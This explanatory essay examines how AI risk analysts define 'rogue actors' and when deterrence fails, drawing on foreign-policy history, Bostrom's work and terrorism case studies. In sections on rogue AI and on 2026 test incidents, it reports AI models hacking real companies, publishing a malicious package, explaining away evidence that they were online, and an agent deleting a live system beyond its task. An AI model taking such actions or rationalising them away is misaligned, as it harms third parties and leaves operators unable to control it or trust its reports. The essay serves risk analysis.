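# Rogue actors in AI risk analysis: how to define them and when deterrence fails

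## What a rogue actor is and where the term comes from

In analyses of catastrophic AI risk, a rogue actor is a person, group or state that might use AI to cause mass harm and that ordinary threats of punishment may not deter. The term appears in strategy papers, academic risk models and essays by people who run AI companies. These writers broadly agree on the definition but differ on who fits it. They took the word "rogue" from American foreign policy, where officials and scholars had already argued over it for years.

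The vagueness matters most to people who write threat models, which describe who might do harm, how, and with what means. Companies and ministries use these models to decide what safeguards to build. An analyst who writes only "rogue actors" has not said whom to worry about or what they could do, because the term fits a biology student with a grudge, a rich sect, or a small state with its own weapons scientists. A chatbot that refuses dangerous questions might stop the student but would hardly slow the state, so the two need separate entries in the model and probably separate controls.

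### Where authors draw the boundary

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang use "rogue actor" to mean a terrorist group or small pariah state. Their paper proposes how governments should handle very powerful AI. They think superpowers can deter one another with threats of mutual sabotage, a scheme they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They would rather keep terrorists away from the technology altogether, by having governments track high-end AI chips and stop smugglers from delivering them to rogue actors. A rogue actor in this sense is roughly any actor that threats can't manage.

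Other writers count only non-state actors. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how smaller wars might add to the danger from AI, relies on a risk model with two quantities. The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try to carry out a catastrophic attack, and the success rate is the share of those attempts that succeed. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of successful attacks in a period. Separating them is useful because AI could lead more people to try by lowering the knowledge barrier, or it could improve the execution of attacks without changing the number of attempts. But neither rate would include a government that used AI to build a plague weapon.

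Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also uses terrorists as an example in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), referring to "rogue actors who want to cause destruction (such as terrorists)". The people this describes vary a good deal. In passages from the essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei notes that many terrorists are fairly well educated, but describes most individual bad actors as disturbed people whose behavior is "unpredictable and irrational". Amodei thinks the unskilled ones among them might have gained the most from AI.

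In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies actors by what they are willing to do, whether they are people or states. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" consists of actors who "would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to ...". Bostrom defines the devastation of civilization as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

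Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Nearly all of them lack the means to cause mass destruction. The danger begins when a new technology gives those means to so many people that some of the 8,000 are among them. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual might cut this sort of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many willing people a given technology would need before catastrophe followed. One way to reach this figure is to note that halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the critical number could lie anywhere across a range of three to six orders of magnitude, that shift covers 5 to 10 percent of the range.

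The residual includes more than suicidal fanatics. Bostrom lists ideological hatred, revenge and delusion as motives, but also extortion and curiosity about what would happen. An extortionist expects to live and collect the money, and a curious person may not have thought about the personal consequences at all. The definition (willing to accept severe personal consequences) therefore does not quite match the list of motives, and an analyst who borrows the term should decide which of them to use.

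Four invented cases show how far apart the definitions are.

| Case | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* | Bostrom's apocalyptic residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small hostile state whose rulers want to stay in power | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| An armed group whose leaders hope to govern one day | Inside | Inside | Outside, unless they would accept ruin |
| A loner who wants everyone to die, including himself | Probably inside | Inside | Inside |
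| A well-meaning laboratory that takes a reckless gamble | Outside | Outside | Outside |

A laboratory that releases something lethal by mistake could kill as many people as a terrorist, but none of these definitions covers it (bottom row). Bostrom discusses accidents under another heading.

### From outlaw states to rogue actors

The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders (2006), in *Setting Boundaries*, traces the idea to the 1970s, when some scholars used the term "pariah states" for countries such as Israel, South Africa, Taiwan and South Korea, which were seeking nuclear weapons. All of these except South Africa were American allies with hostile neighbors. The term described the countries' predicament and did not yet refer to a policy of ostracizing states.

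That came closer on 8 July 1985, when President Ronald Reagan told the American Bar Association that five "outlaw states" were behind much of the world's terrorism: Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba and Nicaragua. He warned the audience not to dismiss terrorism as the erratic work of a few fanatics, since the attacks had strategic purposes, such as driving the United States out of whole regions (Reagan Library, 1985). Later in the speech, he called the rulers of these states "misfits, loony tunes, and squalid criminals". The two descriptions conflict, because a threat may work on someone with a strategic purpose, who has something to lose, while a lunatic may not care. Writers on AI and rogue actors still switch between the two.

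The Clinton administration made the category official. In 1994 Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* on "outlaw" and "backlash" states, and named Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Cuba. Iraq had replaced Nicaragua on the list. American Foreign Relations' *Post–cold War Policy* quotes Lake as wanting the United States to "neutralize, contain and, through selective pressure, perhaps eventually transform" such countries. Saunders points out that the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction had not been a ground for exclusion during the Cold War. Now it was one of the two usual criteria, along with support for terrorism. "Rogue" soon became the favorite adjective. Saunders counted one use of "rogue state" in the Congressional Record for 1987 and 77 for 1999.

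In June 2000 the State Department replaced the term "rogue states" with "states of concern". Its spokesman, Richard Boucher, said that "a single description, one size fits all, doesn't really fit any more". George W. Bush's administration soon went back to "rogue".

The term probably spread easily from states to groups and individuals because American officials already treated both as one problem. Peter Bean, in *Addressing the Proliferation Threat from "Rogue States"*, describes a single effort by these officials to keep weapons of mass destruction from Iran, North Korea and al-Qaeda. "Rogue actor" already covered states, groups and individuals when writers on AI adopted it. Politicians have also applied it to more powerful states. In June 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, called China a "rogue actor", whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reserve the category for terrorists and small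 states.

### The objection that the label is political

The best-known critic of the label is Robert Litwak, a Wilson Center scholar who had earlier directed nonproliferation policy at the National Security Council. In *Rogue States and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2000), he argued that officials were lumping together and demonizing countries with little in common, and so understood each one less well.

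The Wilson Center's *"Rogue States" Approach Is Counterproductive* describes several problems with the label. Litwak held that politics decided which countries were on the list. Cuba was included because of anti-Castro voters in the United States, although, by Litwak's account, it was neither developing weapons of mass destruction nor supporting terrorism. Syria and Pakistan, which had links to terrorism, were left off because Washington needed their help. Once officials had called a country a rogue, they found it hard to defend anything short of containment and isolation at home, which hampered limited openings to North Korea and Iran. The label also damaged goodwill among American allies, who resented US sanctions on countries they preferred to trade and talk with. Eric Rouleau, a former French ambassador, remarked in 1995 that the notion had no equivalent in French political vocabulary.

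Wyn Bowen reached a similar conclusion in *Rogue States* (2000). He welcomed the State Department's change of wording and judged the old term "of dubious analytical utility", since officials had used it to stigmatize governments and rally support for measures against them. According to Saunders, Litwak conceded in his book that the designation rested on real and threatening conduct abroad, except in Cuba's case. He objected that this conduct did not make the countries alike. Litwak later argued that a regime's intentions are a better guide to whether it will seek nuclear weapons than its type is, and pointed out in Bean's profile that the eight states that had "gone nuclear" differed widely in their politics and in the dangers around them.

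The point about allies and sanctions mostly does not apply to AI, since a risk analyst who writes "rogue actor" rarely causes a trade dispute. The point about lumping different actors together applies in full, and perhaps more strongly, because the AI usage covers lone individuals and small cells as well as governments. There is also some reason to worry about selectivity, because a company that writes its own threat model has an obvious motive to look for rogues elsewhere, and the common definitions leave out reckless laboratories.

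### Rogue actors and rogue AI

In this field, "rogue" can also describe the AI system itself. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio calls an AI potentially rogue if it is autonomous and could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". Amodei uses the word both ways in one essay. The rogue actors there are people, but Amodei also writes of the need to be sure that AI systems will not "go rogue and overpower humanity" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

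The cases differ in who directs the harm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks the reader to imagine a powerful population of AI systems as a new country. If the country has hostile aims of its own, the danger is rogue AI. If it only follows instructions, as mercenaries would, the danger comes from whoever gives the instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise covers malicious use and loss of control under separate headings.

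*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a powerful rogue AI as a potential new class of threat actor and a blind spot for defense planning, which has always dealt with states and other human adversaries. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap by applying a method analysts use to profile human hackers to AI systems outside human control. Their two threat models are an AI agent that escapes from its environment and gathers resources, and an agent that an institution has legitimately deployed but that goes beyond what its operators intended. They illustrate the second with an incident from December 2025, in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services had a routine bug to fix but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Because there was no attacker, profiling malicious users would not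 have helped to foresee the incident.

A person who builds a rogue AI on purpose is hard to classify. Bengio thinks this would be the fastest route to a rogue AI, since a single genocidal person could give a system the goal of destroying humanity once the method is public and the hardware is cheap enough. The scenario involves a rogue actor until the system is released and a rogue AI afterwards. Before the release, police might catch the builder or a threat might deter them, but arresting the builder after the release would not shut the system down.

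### Deterrence and the kinds of rogue actor

A human actor is called "rogue" partly because others suspect that threats may not deter it. Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by threatening whoever commits it with a penalty, such as prison. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making it look unlikely to succeed, as a city might do against a germ attack by installing good filters and stockpiling vaccine. Nonproliferation means keeping the means of harm out of an actor's reach, whether or not the actor is discouraged. Bostrom gives the example of having laboratories order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of buying their own synthesis machines.

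People are called "rogue actors" for at least three reasons. An imprudent actor takes a serious risk of catastrophe through misjudgment, haste or carelessness, without seeking it. A terrorist actor uses violence, mainly against civilians, to advance a political, religious or ideological cause. A non-self-preserving actor cares little or not at all about surviving the act, so threats to its life or liberty do little to deter it.

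## How imprudent, terrorist and non-self-preserving actors differ

Imprudent, terrorist and non-self-preserving actors are each unusual in a different way. An imprudent actor misjudges the danger, a terrorist actor wants something that most people would never want, and a non-self-preserving actor cares unusually little about staying alive.

| Type | Beliefs about the danger | Goals | Value placed on its own survival |
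|---|---|---|---|
| Imprudent | Too optimistic, or never thought through | Ordinary, such as profit, knowledge or the public good | Ordinary |
| Terrorist | Often accurate | A cause, with harm to civilians as the means | Varies, and leaders often hope to live and rule |
| Non-self-preserving | Often accurate, sometimes with strange beliefs about death | Anything from a private grievance to the end of humanity | Little or none |

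The types overlap. A suicide bomber who dies for a political movement belongs in both the second and third rows. An extortionist who builds a plague weapon only as a bluff has criminal goals, but if the germ escapes, the catastrophe comes from misjudgment. Answering the three questions separately for each actor is safer than assigning each actor to one row.

The word "irrational" describes none of these actors well. People usually call someone irrational when his actions make no sense given what he wants and believes. A reckless laboratory may reason well from a bad estimate of the risk, and a terrorist group may choose effective means to a horrible end. Indifference to death is an unusual preference, not an error in reasoning. Amodei may be right that many lone attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, but calling them irrational leaves open whether they misread the world, want something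 terrible or have stopped caring whether they live.

### Imprudent actors and the unilateralist's curse

Careful, well-meaning people can cause a disaster simply because there are many of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how this happens when each member of a group can act alone, whatever the others think. The most optimistic member then, in effect, decides for everyone. In one of the paper's examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

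The model behind this is short. Let V* be the true value of the step, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Each actor's estimate equals V* plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. When V* is negative, an actor wrongly goes ahead if its error is larger than −V*, which happens with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). If there are N actors and their errors are independent, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. So the probability that at least one goes ahead is

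P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each actor has a 10 percent chance of wrongly going ahead. With 5 actors, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. With 20 actors, the probability is 88 percent.

Actors can misjudge a harmful step even when the decision isn't close. If their errors follow a normal distribution, a 10 percent chance of misjudgment means that the step's true value is about 1.3 standard deviations below zero. If the step is somewhat less harmful, at one standard deviation below zero, the odds that at least one of four actors will misjudge it are about even.

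The actors in the model are not selfish, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. But the one who goes ahead is often the one who most overestimated the value of acting, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the equivalent adjustment for actors whose errors have the same spread as the true values. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four, the threshold is 1. They doubt that people could often do this calculation, and suggest simpler rules, such as deferring to an existing institution or a majority vote. In their model, a vote among five actors does nearly as well as perfect knowledge.

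*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* disputes the common belief that the unilateralist's curse afflicts agents of every kind. The bidding example supports this objection, since actors who understand their position can correct for it. Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends the conclusion in its title. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks who ignored their peers produced much progress, and that their own principle seems to count against Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The idea of the curse seems to hold up better for catastrophic risk than for leaks and heresies, because nobody can take back a released pathogen.

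All of these figures assume that the actors' errors are independent, which often won't be true. If 20 laboratories all rely on the same safety study, they are right or wrong together, and the probability that at least one goes ahead falls from 88 percent to 10 percent. If they rely on four independent studies, it is 34 percent. An average of two laboratories err in each case. Sharing a study therefore lowers the risk if a single release would do all the damage, but when the shared study is wrong, all 20 laboratories go ahead at once. A vote among them wouldn't prevent this, because they would all be making the same mistake.

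Actors who share judgments may also share optimism, which raises p. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, in an earlier version (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), notes that a strong enough optimism bias could lead even a single actor to take a very harmful step. That would be ordinary bad judgment, unrelated to the curse.

AI might make people's judgments more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* suggests that many independent forecasters could become equivalent to only three to five if they consult the same few AI models. This would happen only if the models shared errors and people adopted them.

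### Respectable companies as imprudent actors

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their AI models had broken into real organizations' computers during security tests. These are large companies with security staff and reputations to protect, and none of them wanted this to happen.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. The company's models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a mock network and find a hidden piece of text. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had noticed. In July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in by its own models, Anthropic began a search of 141,006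 test runs, which turned up three incidents, the earliest from April. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not detected anything.

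A second search found a fourth incident, from January. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts (2026)*, Anthropic called the July disclosures evidence of "a failure of operational security" and admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

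Meta's case became public on August 6. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Irregular had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps others manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov she was surprised the developers had not been watching their models in real time. A source familiar with the Meta case partly excused the error, telling CNN (2026) that tests have to become more complex as models improve, which leaves more room for mistakes.

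Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test by Irregular (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The models reportedly took no data. Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July but thought it did not have to disclose them publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them in September, after a newspaper reported them.

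These cases are better examples of carelessness than of the unilateralist's curse. The curse concerns people who weigh a risk and get it wrong, whereas here nobody seems to have weighed the risk of an open connection. The cases also show how errors become correlated, because all three companies had hired the same contractor. A press report quoted on Simon Willison's weblog (2026) links Irregular to OpenAI's disclosures as well. An analyst who treated each company as separate evidence of how often developers make mistakes would be counting one supplier's mistakes several times.

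The companies' carelessness was only part of the cause. In July Anthropic put most of the blame on the test setup, but by September it had concluded that its models had also behaved recklessly and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. Mythos 5 behaved the worst. The same events therefore belong partly under rogue AI. They were tiny by the standards of catastrophes, but developers were running tests designed to bring out hacking ability, with the models' usual safeguards switched off, and for months nobody established whether the models could get out of the test environment.

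### Aum Shinrikyo and the aims of terrorists

On March 20, 1995, members of the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. The sect had already used sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight.

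Aum had more resources than most terrorist groups, including trained scientists among its members, its own weapons laboratory from 1990, and enough money to fund several weapons projects for years. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes its biological weapons program as the most extensive any non-state group is known to have run.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological program nevertheless failed. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* reports that members made large amounts of botulinum toxin and sprayed it from trucks near American military bases, the Imperial Palace and the Japanese parliament. They had made it so crudely that it was harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighborhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained about the smell, but no people fell ill. The trade publication OODA Loop adds that the wet mixture kept clogging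 the sprayers, and that the strains the scientists had ordered from a commercial firm could not have hurt anyone.

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, led the main study of these efforts, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). His team interviewed leading members of the sect, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Danzig said the sect had more success with chemicals because a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas biology takes practice: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)).

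There is evidence both that the sect was pursuing a strategy and that it was trying to bring on the end of the world. It ran candidates for office before it turned to mass violence, and The Strategist attributes the turn to its defeat at the polls. The Matsumoto attack targeted judges hearing a land dispute against the sect, and by March 1995 its leaders expected a police raid. All this looks like an organization fighting its enemies and protecting itself. But OODA Loop reports that the sect's scientists hoped to hasten the doomsday their leader had foretold, and Zanders calls the sect apocalyptic.

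The two readings are compatible. A group can believe that the world is about to end, expect to survive and rule what is left, and meanwhile attack the judges who stand in its way. The men who released the sarin in Tokyo had drivers waiting to take them away, so they evidently meant to live. Aum therefore belongs in the terrorist row, with unusually extreme goals, and mostly outside the non-self-preserving one. Bleek also concludes that repeated failure did not discourage the sect, which matters for whether good defenses would deter such a group.

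### Actors who do not expect to survive

The Order of the Solar Temple was a small esoteric movement based mainly in Switzerland, France and Canada. In October 1994, 53 of its members died in Switzerland and Quebec. Sixteen more people died in France in December 1995 and five in Quebec in March 1997, as Mayer (1999) relates in *Our terrestrial journey is coming to an end*. In total, 74 people died. The movement had 442 members in 1989, according to CDAMM's *Order of the Solar Temple*, so most members seem to have survived.

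The movement's leader, Joseph Di Mambro, had planned the deaths as a "transit" that would carry the core members to another planet. Massimo Introvigne, a sociologist of religion, traces the preparations to about 1993, when members began to dissent openly and Canadian police arrested some of them over illegal weapons. The 1994 deaths included both homicides and suicides. Swiss newspapers first described the dead as typical cult victims from the margins of society, but Introvigne notes that they had to drop this description when it emerged that many members were solidly middle class.

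These people may have had a normal desire to go on existing but an unusual belief about death. Those who believed in the transit expected to continue somewhere else, and in a declaration that Mayer quotes, members wrote that "we will return stronger than ever". An outsider could hardly tell them from people who place no value on their own survival, because a threat of prison or execution means little to either. But someone who holds a false belief might change his mind, as several members did when they began to doubt Di Mambro's revelations.

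The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka sent out suicide bombers for years while fighting for a separate state. The bombers died, but their commanders wanted territory, recruits and a government of their own, and had all of these to lose. A threat model should list a suicide bomber and the organization behind the attack as separate actors, because the organization chooses the target and supplies the explosives but is not suicidal. The Solar Temple had no comparable leadership after October 1994, because its leaders died along with their followers.

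The comparison also shows that indifference to survival doesn't by itself make someone a danger to the public. The Solar Temple directed its violence almost entirely at its own members, while Aum attacked strangers, and most of its attackers planned to survive.

### Who would want to kill everyone?

Writers on catastrophic risk worry most about omnicidal actors, who would kill everybody if they could. Émile Torres complained in 2016 that scholars had given them surprisingly little attention. In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), Torres calls the dangers that such people pose "agential risks", and includes people who would cause an existential catastrophe by accident as well as those who would do it on purpose. According to the overview *Who shapes global risk*, Torres followed this with two papers in 2018 that tried to catalogue every kind of agent who might cause such a catastrophe.

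*How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 essay by Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe in the magazine Aeon, defines the apocalyptic residual more broadly than Bostrom had in 2019. It gives much the same motives, including "nihilistic destructiveness", but defines the residual as the fraction of people who would choose any given "imprudent, immoral or self-defeating action". These people no longer have to be willing to sacrifice a great deal, so the definition covers all three types compared here.

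An actor's motive doesn't reliably indicate their type. Hatred can drive a terrorist who hopes to live or one who hopes to die. A deluded person may mean well but have false beliefs about the world, and someone who is merely curious seems to be an extreme case of imprudence. Only nihilistic destructiveness comes close to implying that the actor doesn't mind dying.

An actor's motive also doesn't show how much destruction they want. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* argues that earlier work concentrated on who these agents are and why they act, and that their aims are largely separate from both. It distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. The aim also affects whether the actor can plan to survive. Someone who wants to kill most people can plan to be among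 the survivors, and someone who wants an apocalyptic war may expect to be on the winning side, but anyone who sincerely wants human extinction has to accept dying too.

This literature is better evidence that such people exist than of how many there are. A list of motives doesn't show how many people hold them, and people who say they want everyone dead may never try to kill anyone. Bostrom's figure of more than one in a million is a judgment about plausibility and isn't based on a survey.

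Motives may also change. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who wrote a reply to Bostrom, proposes shrinking the residual through "antitotalitarian deradicalization and deprogramming". That might work on people who took their aims from an ideology or a sect, as Aum's scientists did, but it would be little help against extortionists or a laboratory that has misjudged its own experiment.

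## Which rogue actors can be deterred, and by what

A threat can deter people without changing what they want, as long as it convinces them that acting would leave them worse off. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on what the actor has to lose. Most terrorist groups, and nearly all governments that others call rogue, have something they would hate to lose, but a lone attacker who is ready to die may have almost nothing to lose.

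### A simple model of deterrence

Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, give the basic rule in words. Terrorists and their supporters will hold back when the risks of detection and punishment outweigh the benefits of a successful attack multiplied by its probability of success. Adding the cost of the attempt gives a formula. An actor attacks when

pB > qC + K

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, B is what success is worth to the actor, q is the chance that someone identifies and punishes the actor, C is how bad the punishment would be for the actor, and K is the money, time and effort the attempt would take. B, C and K depend on how the actor values these things, so the same prison sentence might mean a high C for one person and a low C for another.

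Suppose success is worth 100, p is 0.6, q is 0.5 and K, the loss from making the attempt, is 5. The attack is then worth 60 on average. If C, the loss from being punished, is 200, the expected loss is 0.5 × 200 + 5 = 105, and the actor holds back. For an actor who doesn't much mind prison or death, C might be only 10. The expected loss then falls to 10, and the actor attacks. Even certain punishment would raise the loss only to 15. If K stays at 5, only denial can stop this actor, and it has to push the chance of success below 0.10.

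| Actor | Expected benefit (pB) | Expected cost (qC + K) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears punishment (C = 200) | 60 | 105 | Holds back |
| Barely minds punishment (C = 10) | 60 | 10 | Attacks |
| Barely minds punishment, which is certain (q = 1) | 60 | 15 | Attacks |
| Barely minds punishment, faces strong defenses (p = 0.09) | 9 | 10 | Holds back |
| Fears punishment, but is hard to identify (q = 0.25) | 60 | 55 | Attacks |

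Threats work better early in a plot, when success is still unlikely. Trager and Zagorcheva describe the attacks of September 11, 2001, as the end of about five years of recruiting, fund-raising and flight lessons. If the actor who fears punishment starts out with a 20 percent chance of success, any chance of punishment above 7.5 percent deters it at that stage. Once success looks 60 percent likely, the chance of punishment has to exceed 27.5 percent.

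Real people don't seem to weigh q and C equally, although doubling either has the same effect in the formula. *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Wolfowicz and colleagues whose title says that more arrests and convictions deter terrorism but longer sentences do not. If that is right, governments gain more by catching people than by threatening them with harsher penalties.

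To be deterred, an actor must understand the threat and give some weight to what it could lose, but it doesn't need to do any arithmetic. Trager and Zagorcheva cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that deterrence theory can be broadly right even if people are far from fully rational.

### When the actor misjudges the danger

An imprudent actor needs separate treatment, because it isn't trying to cause harm and doesn't expect to cause any. Suppose a laboratory would gain 10 from a risky experiment and lose 1,000 if there were an accident. The true risk of an accident is 5 percent, so the expected loss is 50, five times the gain. But the laboratory thinks the risk is 0.5 percent, which would make the expected loss only 5, so it goes ahead.

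Now the government threatens a penalty of 500 after any accident. An official who knows the true risk will calculate that this adds 25 to the laboratory's expected costs, which seems like enough to deter it. But by the laboratory's own estimate of the risk, the penalty adds only 2.5, for a total of 7.5, and the experiment still seems worthwhile. The penalty would have to exceed 1,000 to change the decision, and a laboratory that had just lost 1,000 might be unable to pay it.

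A guaranteed penalty of 6 for running the experiment at all works much better. The laboratory now expects to lose 11, so it stops. This penalty works despite being much smaller because it doesn't depend on the laboratory's opinion of the danger. It still depends on inspection, and if the laboratory thought inspectors would catch only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than 10.

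The same penalty would also stop a careful laboratory whose risk really was 0.5 percent and whose experiment was worth doing, so regulators need to aim it specifically at dangerous conduct. In the break-ins during AI security tests, for instance, they could have penalized developers for running hacking tests without first checking that the models had no internet connection. Persuasion might also work, because the laboratory that underestimated its risk would drop the experiment without any penalty if someone convinced it that the risk was above 1 percent.

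### The argument over deterring terrorists

Much of the modern debate goes back to the White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*, a chapter of the National Security Strategy that George W. Bush's administration published in September 2002. The administration considered threats of retaliation "less likely to work" against the leaders of rogue states, who were more willing to gamble with their people's lives than Soviet leaders had been. It said that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work" against terrorists, because their fighters sought martyrdom and they had no state to protect. It concluded that the United States had to be ready to strike first.

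The administration kept some role for deterrence. The same chapter recommends preparing to limit the damage from weapons of mass destruction, partly to persuade enemies that using them would not get them what they wanted, which is deterrence by denial. Record (2003), an early analyst of the policy, reports its conclusion about rogue states in hedged terms, saying that Cold War deterrence did "not necessarily work" against those seeking such weapons.

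The Heritage Foundation's *The New National Security Strategy* defends the policy, using the 2001 attacks as its main evidence. Osama bin Laden and his Taliban hosts in Afghanistan could have expected an American response, but acted anyway.

Wilner (2011), in *Deterring the Undeterrable*, replies that the attacks did not test deterrence, because the United States had never credibly threatened al-Qaeda. Bin Laden had watched American forces leave Lebanon after the bombings of 1983 and Somalia after a battle in 1993. In 2000 al-Qaeda bombed an American warship, the USS Cole, and the United States did not retaliate. Trager and Zagorcheva cite a count of 2,400 terrorist incidents against Americans between 1983 and 1998, to which the United States responded with military force three times. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the al-Qaeda theorist Abu al-Walid al-Masri called bin Laden a "catastrophic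 leader" who had misjudged American power.

So the attackers had good reason to expect a mild response. But a stronger threat might not have stopped them, since al-Qaeda kept plotting against airliners in 2006 and 2009, after the United States had shown how forcefully it would respond.

Another reply is that "terrorists" is too broad a word. The RAND study *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002) divides al-Qaeda into leaders, lieutenants, financiers, recruiters, foot soldiers and supporters. A rich financier has a lot to lose. Even people willing to die care whether the attack works, since there is little glory in dying on a failed mission, and the leaders who send them dislike uncertainty.

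Davis and Jenkins, however, only partly side with the optimists. They call deterrence "too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism and prefer a broader idea of "influence", which ranges from co-opting people to crushing them as a warning to others. They thought al-Qaeda's top leaders would have to be eradicated. Trager and Zagorcheva also concede that no state can deter a highly motivated group whose preferences are exactly opposed to its own, though they think this describes only parts of al-Qaeda from the American point of view.

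Wilner finds the distinction between deterrence and influence "a little disingenuous", since deterrence is a way of influencing people. But he then counts rewards, religious debate and killing individual leaders as possible deterrents. Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that terrorists can be deterred. A person writing a threat model needs to know which threat, against which people, would prevent which act. Sin makes a similar point with the example of a government that tries to destroy a group militarily while also trying to deter it from acquiring chemical or biological weapons. The deterrence can succeed even if the group never gives up violence.

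### What terrorist groups stand to lose

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a Muslim separatist group in the southern Philippines, kept fighting after government forces overran its main camp in July 2000, so losing fighters and territory was evidently not enough to stop it. But the group cared most about autonomy for its region, and the government seemed willing to grant some. According to Trager and Zagorcheva, the prospect of autonomy gave the group something new to lose.

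After September 2001, American and Philippine officials threatened to put the Moro Islamic Liberation Front on the US list of foreign terrorist organizations, which would have made it harder for the group to raise money abroad. In November 2002 the group promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and of Jemaah Islamiah, a militant network in Southeast Asia. It later gave the Philippine army intelligence on Abu Sayyaf, a kidnapping gang with ties to bin Laden.

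Trager and Zagorcheva compare this with the direct use of force. In 2002, about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops pursued Abu Sayyaf. They killed several hundred of its members, but most of its leaders survived and the violence moved to another island. The comparison is only suggestive, because Abu Sayyaf wanted ransom money more than political change, and a political bargain might not have worked on it. The separatists also hadn't fully changed their position. As late as October 2003, the American ambassador was warning that their region would lose $30 million in aid unless they cut their ties with Jemaah Islamiah.

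Governments can also put pressure on a group's sponsors. In the 1990s Syria let the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which was fighting the Turkish state, operate from its territory. After Turkey massed troops on the border and threatened to invade, Syria expelled the party's leader, Abdullah Öcalan. Turkish authorities captured him in Kenya in 1999. Wilner thinks such threats work best when the sponsor has little in common with the group and the group depends heavily on the sponsor. He cites Shmuel Bar's study of Israel's experience, which found that punishing sponsors worked well against Hezbollah and Fatah but much less well against Hamas, the most independent of the three. If AI models can supply expertise that a group once needed a government to provide, more groups may become as independent as Hamas and harder to deter through their sponsors.

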